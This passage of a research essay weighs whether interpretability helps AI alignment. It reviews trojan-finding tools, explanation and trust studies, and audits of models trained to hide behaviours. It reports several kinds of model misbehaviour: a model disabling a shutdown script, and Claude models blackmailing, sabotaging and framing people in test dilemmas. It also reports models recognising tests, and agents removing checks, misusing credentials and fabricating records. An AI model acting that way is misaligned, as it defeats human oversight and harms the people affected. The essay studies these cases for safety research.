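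The other three of the best methods look for patches that change the prediction when pasted into a photograph. They are closer to decision boundary analysis than to feature visualization, because they search for changes that cross the boundary and require those changes to be recognizable. One of them, SNAFUE, uses patches from real photographs, and it also found flaws that nobody had planted. Adding a cat made one network classify an envelope as a carton, and adding a young child made it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle.

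Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice test are a narrow basis for judging these tools. Real flaws are probably harder to find, because networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly and developers don't get eight possible answers to choose from.

### Trust and over-reliance

People also use explanations to decide when to trust a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, randomly assigned 180 people without a background in computer vision to nine groups. Eight groups saw a bird classifier's predictions with one kind of explanation each, and the ninth saw only the predictions. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right or wrong. By this measure, a participant's trust is justified when these judgments match the classifier's actual results.

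The groups that saw TCAV or counterfactual explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations, but the five groups that saw heatmaps did not. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, compared with 7.2 for the counterfactuals. In another test, participants compared three networks of different quality on images that all three had classified correctly. Counterfactuals helped them most to tell which network was more reliable, and heatmaps didn't help.

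The study does not fully support its title. "Attention" here means heatmaps such as Grad-CAM and LIME for a convolutional network, so the study provides no evidence about attention weights in transformers. It had about 20 people per group, so it is modest evidence for counterfactuals.

Explanations can also make people trust a model when they shouldn't. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a language model, some of them wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

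These explanations were arguments for an answer, not descriptions of how the model reached it, so the result does not apply directly to heatmaps. But its likely causes are not specific to text. Kim and colleagues suggest that people often don't engage deeply with an explanation and rely on superficial cues such as fluency. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When that model was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

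However, people can distinguish right AI suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants first answered by themselves and then saw an AI's suggestion. They switched to it 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. The content of an explanation also seems to matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Users can check such evidence much more easily than a claim about the model's internal state.

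### Predicting a model with a hidden rule

In all these studies, the result depends on both the explanation and the people reading it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) used the same language model as the reader throughout and varied only the information it received. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to follow hidden rules, which depended on one to four of the ten properties in each description. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car, including its brand, price and fuel economy, and answers whether to buy it. One copy, whose rule depended only on fuel economy, answered "yes" for cars that get few miles per gallon. The other scenarios concerned choosing films and detecting policy violations.

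The researchers trained a third of the models to give a true explanation after each answer, a third to cite a false rule based on entirely different properties, and the rest to answer without explaining.

This control is necessary because an auditor can simply ask a model why it gave an answer. If that reveals the rule, an auditor who also uses an internal tool will succeed whether or not the tool contributed anything. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add:

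gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here X is a new input, Y is the model's answer to it, D is the set of example answers, V is the model's explanation of itself and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise a perfect auditor's accuracy by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already states the whole rule, I is 0 and the tool doesn't help the auditor predict Y.

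For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for those inputs. It wrote its best guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. "Asking the model" means starting the model's reply with its own answer and "because", then letting it continue.

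| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP (modified gradient) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

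Asking the models to explain themselves worked best when they had learned to do so truthfully, but was worse than using no tool when they had learned a false rule. Otherwise, the best tool was RelP, which changes some steps in the gradient calculation. It raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7% when the models had not learned to explain themselves, and to 78.7% when they had learned false explanations. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so smaller differences mean little.

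The remaining tools did not reliably help. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate states into words, and circuit tracing maps how features influence each other as the model computes its answer. The sparse autoencoder features came with automatically written descriptions, which makes them the tool in this test most similar to feature visualization.

The plain gradient also measures the decision boundary. It is the gradient of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, so it points at right angles to the boundary between the two answers. Zhong and colleagues computed the length of this gradient for each token and added up the lengths for each property. A property scores high if small changes to it would quickly move the input toward or away from the boundary. The score doesn't show the direction of that movement or the distance to the boundary.

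Consistent with this, the gradients helped much more with naming the right properties than with predicting answers. Without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score for naming properties from 61.6% to 78.4%. But knowing that fuel economy matters is not the same as knowing the threshold at which the answer changes. With rules based on four properties, even predictions made with RelP were correct only 60.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the examples alone.

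Relevant and irrelevant features can also have similar scores on individual inputs. In one model whose rule was to buy any used car, RelP gave the car's condition a score of 7.85 and the irrelevant price a score of 6.82 for one input.

To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers examined what determined each tool's scores for the properties. Whether a property was part of the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the plain gradient's, but at most 2% for the logit lens and the autoencoder features. The logit lens and autoencoder scores depended more on which property was being scored, or on neither factor. For example, a feature for car brands is active whenever the text mentions a BMW, even if the brand has no effect on the answer.

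The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend 25.5 hours trying to improve the method. It tested 78 versions and found only small gains over RelP. It also tried attention weights, which made predictions worse, and discarded them. This suggests that attention weights may not help here, even though attention was a natural place to look for the rule because the fine-tuning had changed only the query and value tables of the attention heads. But this was one quick attempt, not a systematic test of attention maps.

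One baseline was a simple program that generated 200,000 possible rules, kept those consistent with the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote. Without access to the model's internals, it reached 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, about as good as the plain gradient. However, the program knew what form the rules took, which no auditor of a real model would know.

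The rules were artificial, the properties appeared explicitly in the text, and the model was very small by current standards. The auditor also couldn't choose which inputs to test. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in harder ones. Their argument is reasonable for rules of this kind, but less certain for behavior a model acquired in its original training, because fine-tuning may store a rule in ways these tools weren't designed to detect.

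### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

A real auditor doesn't know what kind of behavior to look for and can ask as many questions as time allows. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit it.

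The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

The three best tools all work by prompting. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. User persona sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Marks and colleagues had used the first two in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), reasoning that a model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it outside that role.

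By themselves, these techniques did no better than chatting. When a second model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user persona sampling and 51.6% for prefilling. Most of the gain came from models that had learned from documents. With text completion, the agent found the hidden behavior in more than 80% of audits of those models.

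The internal tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and often made results worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group, as in Pando. Steering the model's activations toward honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

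The options did not include attention maps or gradients, the most useful tool in Pando. The comparison also can't show how much information the internal tools contained. Zhong and colleagues object that an auditor with unlimited questions can often get the hidden information directly from the model, so a tool adds little. For someone who only wants to choose a tool, this is a reason to ask the model more questions.

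Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could bring up relevant evidence without improving the audit, because the agent used the tools too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't use it to reach the right guess. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is far behind the best current models, so a stronger one might get more out of the same tools.

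## Does transparency promote alignment with human values?

Even an explanation that turns up the right evidence, as some did in AuditBench, doesn't improve a model by itself. For transparency to make a model better aligned, five things have to be true:

1. The explanation correctly describes what the model computes.
2. It covers the situations that matter, including rare ones.
3. People can recognize in it a conflict with their values.
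4. Someone can and will correct the model.
5. The correction also holds in new situations.

If each premise had a hypothetical 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises can therefore be unlikely to all hold even when each is fairly likely. A false premise can also do harm, because people who trust a wrong explanation may approve a model they would otherwise have tested further.

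### Accuracy and coverage

The first premise is often false. For example, two units can respond most strongly to the same input but differently to nearly every other input, and researchers have changed attention maps without changing the model's answers.

People can also make an explanation inaccurate on purpose. Sengupta and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment with a model that based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race. The experimenters manipulated SHAP, the method that estimates Shapley values, so that it attributed the decisions to a more innocuous attribute such as age. An auditor who relied on SHAP would have judged the model fair.

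An incomplete explanation can still be good enough to act on if someone tests it. The description of CLIP's "finance" neuron implied that dollar signs would mislead the model, and tests confirmed this, even though the neuron may also respond to other things.

Coverage is harder to achieve because the behavior people fear most may occur in one conversation out of millions, and an explanation of an ordinary prediction has little bearing on it. General descriptions of a model's parts can also have gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers mapped combinations of neurons to concepts and then examined them more closely. A combination they thought meant "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also reported different maps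 of the same model.

Testing a model's behavior also leaves gaps. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so it has to rely on tests in more limited settings. Incomplete coverage is a reason to combine behavioral tests with explanations, and it counts against transparency only if people treat an explanation as conclusive.

### Recognizing a conflict

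Even an accurate explanation helps only if the person reading it can see what is wrong. The problem was easy to see in the CLIP neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It is harder to see when the explanation refers to pixels or layers instead of concepts people use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and learns little from a map of active pixels. Similarly, a developer can't do much with the finding that layers 7 and 9 interact. Models that judge similarity as people do may have features that are easier to recognize.

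People can also see a conflict where there is none. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of math problems. Partway through, it learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. This looks like a model protecting itself against human control.

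The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused. It had been told to finish the problems and also to accept the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This explanation corrected a mistaken alarm, and the researchers reached it using only the written reasoning and a changed prompt.

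The amount of material is another difficulty. Even GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times. People who want to compare descriptions of that many neurons with their values will probably leave the work to other models, which have flaws too.

In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave judge models an AI's response and asked whether the response broke a rule. In one case, the AI had said melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and told the user to try it for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it saw that rule as part of the whole Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models.

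The inconsistency was nearly always toward leniency, and it grew with the number of rules in every model tested. Asking the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. These judges assessed responses rather than explanations of a network's internals. But checking thousands of neuron descriptions against a long list of human values is a similar task, so an auditor who gave it to a judge might well miss violations for the same reason.

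### Who can make the correction

Orgad and colleagues call an insight actionable if it leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose beyond interpretability research. They think few insights have met this standard. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

Most methods for examining a network require its weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private. An outside auditor may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to test whether a specific change to an input changes the prediction, but not to draw an attention map.

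On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One of them, Goodfire, will analyze the internals of models during training. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

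A developer that learns of a problem also has to be willing to give something up to fix it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. This is a substantial sacrifice in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. It is some evidence that a developer will accept delays for safety in general. But the company said no incident had prompted the decision, so it doesn't show what a developer would do if an explanation revealed a flaw in a profitable model.

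A developer could use an explanation to find a fault and ordinary training to correct it. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and further training often changed a language model's behavior more effectively than interpretability methods did.

### Whether the correction carries over

Training that fixes a fault in one setting may leave it in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with Claude models that had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Across these tests, the model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

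They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats without software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fall back on what it had learned from earlier text, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

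The obvious fix was to train on examples resembling the tests. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three tests, after training on different datasets.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
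| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behavior in almost the same situation as the tests made surprisingly little difference. Adding reasons for the behavior helped far more. Conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though they looked quite unlike the tests.

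The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

The advice data also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Such a correction can be worse than none, because the test can no longer be used to detect the remaining problem.

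An explanation can lose its value when developers train a model against it. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that is active when a model deceives users, and the developer trains the model until the feature stays inactive. The model may have stopped deceiving users, or it may now deceive them without that feature. The auditor can't tell which from the feature alone, so someone has to check the model with evidence the developer didn't use in training.

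Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic similarly reports that teaching models the content of their specification before alignment training improved how they generalized from that training.

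Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful in December, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. The experiments showed that some training generalizes much better than other training, but they covered a limited set of tests on older models. Nobody can yet reliably predict how broadly a given correction will generalize.

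Teaching a model reasons greatly reduced its misbehavior, and comparing the training data didn't require understanding individual neurons or attention heads. This is the best evidence for the view that better training does more for alignment than transparency does. However, one reason Lindsey gives for studying models' internals is the need to anticipate how training will shape alignment. If an explanation could show whether a model had learned a general principle or a narrow habit, it would provide information that the test scores don't.

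### Why transparency is not sufficient

The strongest version of the claim is that transparency is enough for alignment. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* comes closest to this. It imagines that researchers have "solved" interpretability, so that developers could suppress the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deception, find out exactly why it had behaved strangely, and monitor it in use with something like a near-perfect brain scan. On this view, many of the hardest problems in AI safety would be solved or much closer to a solution.

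That seems right for faults the developer wants to remove. But knowing how to reduce deception in a model also means knowing how to increase it, so complete understanding would help people with bad aims too.

A model can also be transparent from the start and still treat people badly. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each £1,000 of annual income, subtracts 20 points if they are over 60, and lends to anyone with at least 30. A 40-year-old who earns £45,000 has 45 points and gets the loan, while a 65-year-old with the same income has 25 and does not. Everyone can understand this formula and see that it discriminates by age, but it will remain in use until the lender changes it or is forced to.

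The lender may not agree that anything is wrong, and an explanation can't settle whose values should count. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. The constitution ranks Anthropic above the businesses that use Claude in their products, and those businesses above the people who talk to it.

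If a perfect explanation showed that Claude refused a user's request because a business had told it to, the business might call this aligned behavior and the user might not. They would agree about what the model had done and why, but disagree about who should have been able to decide, and more information about the network wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Sengupta and colleagues want interpretability to be a design principle, but they accept that mechanistic interpretability alone cannot solve the alignment problem. Mowshowitz considers Cammarata's finding that most neurons are understandable to be an important advance, but says it doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved, let alone alignment.

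### What would make transparency necessary

A model can behave well without anyone understanding why. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but expressed great concern about future ones. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that alignment still relies on further training and data selection rather than on an understanding of models. If both are right, transparency was not necessary for those models to become as aligned as they were.

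Orgad and colleagues make a more careful claim, that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". They argue that alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, and that different aims can produce the same behavior. One model might refuse to help with a crime because it has learned to avoid harm, while another might refuse because it has learned to pass tests, and help when it thinks nobody is checking. If they gave identical answers in every test, the results could not distinguish them.

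Sengupta and colleagues similarly argue for building transparency into models from the beginning. Training and testing are usually based on a model's outputs, so a model can do well on both even if its reasoning is unsafe. They propose that developers favor modular or sparsely connected designs, which should be easier for people to oversee. Researchers could then refute a wrong explanation by changing one component and observing the effect on the model's behavior.

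Transparency is necessary in this sense only if inspecting the network can reveal some dangerous aims that no practical test of behavior would detect. It must also be true that no other evidence, such as knowledge of how the model was trained, could give people the same assurance.

There is good evidence that behavioral tests can miss problems. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misalignment in existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the network's activations that represented awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly corrected for this awareness, so even 8% may not be the true rate.

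Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, reading a model's reasoning, as the researchers did in the shutdown experiment, will reveal less.

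Awareness of tests doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the test they are taking, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

The evidence that inspection reveals what tests miss is weaker. In AuditBench, tools that examined a model's internals helped less than varied prompting, and Pando found only modest gains from the best gradient method. The Sonnet 4.5 result is more encouraging, but the researchers were looking for something they already suspected.

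The word "fully" also matters in the claim by Orgad and colleagues. No behavioral test can prove that a model will never act on a harmful aim, but existing interpretability methods can't prove it either. If people accept less than proof, whether transparency is necessary depends on how much assurance they need, which should rise with the harm a model could do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, so interpretability has to mature soon enough to be useful.

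### Judging transparency by what it adds

The most modest reading is that transparency helps, and one can compare it with other uses of the same time and money. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described roughly this approach in December 2025. Over the previous year, they had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and begun to choose problems that matter for safety. They measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete tasks chosen to indicate progress toward a larger goal.

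Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. They spent much of their time in 2024 making the autoencoders' approximations more accurate, without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For instance, they had expected a classifier built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

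They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the network at all. This advice makes sense if the aim is a safer model rather than transparency for its own sake, because an attention map adds nothing when asking the model a question gives the same answer.

Nanda and colleagues partly acknowledge the risks of this approach. A method can do well on a proxy task without advancing the real goal. For example, a lie detector might catch only models that write down their intention to lie. Nanda and colleagues recommend checking for this, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their proposal, objects that they don't explain how a researcher would notice the problem. They also accept that the most important discoveries might come from open-ended research with no obvious use, and want some of the field to continue it.

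Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One use of this work is investigating incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A record of the model's behavior shows what it did, but developers also need to know why, because a misread instruction and deliberate deception call for different corrections.

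OpenAI describes three ways of measuring alignment, all based on what models do. It runs fixed tests for known faults, monitors models during training and real use, and has AI agents search for new ways to make a model misbehave. These auditor agents change a task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data.

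Such a search resembles decision boundary analysis in that both look for changes to the input that change what the model does. It needs no access to the model's internals and can cover whole tasks, whereas most boundary studies concern a single classification. But like a search for counterfactuals, it can miss cases that exist.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehavior, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that models keep getting better at recognizing artificial tests. An explanation based on a network's internals could be most helpful in these cases, even if only moderately accurate, as long as it fails for different reasons than the tests do.

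A fair experiment would give two teams the same flawed model and the same budget for testing and training. One team could also use feature visualizations, attention maps or boundary analysis, but these would have to come out of its budget. Independent evaluators would then compare the two corrected models in situations that neither team had seen.
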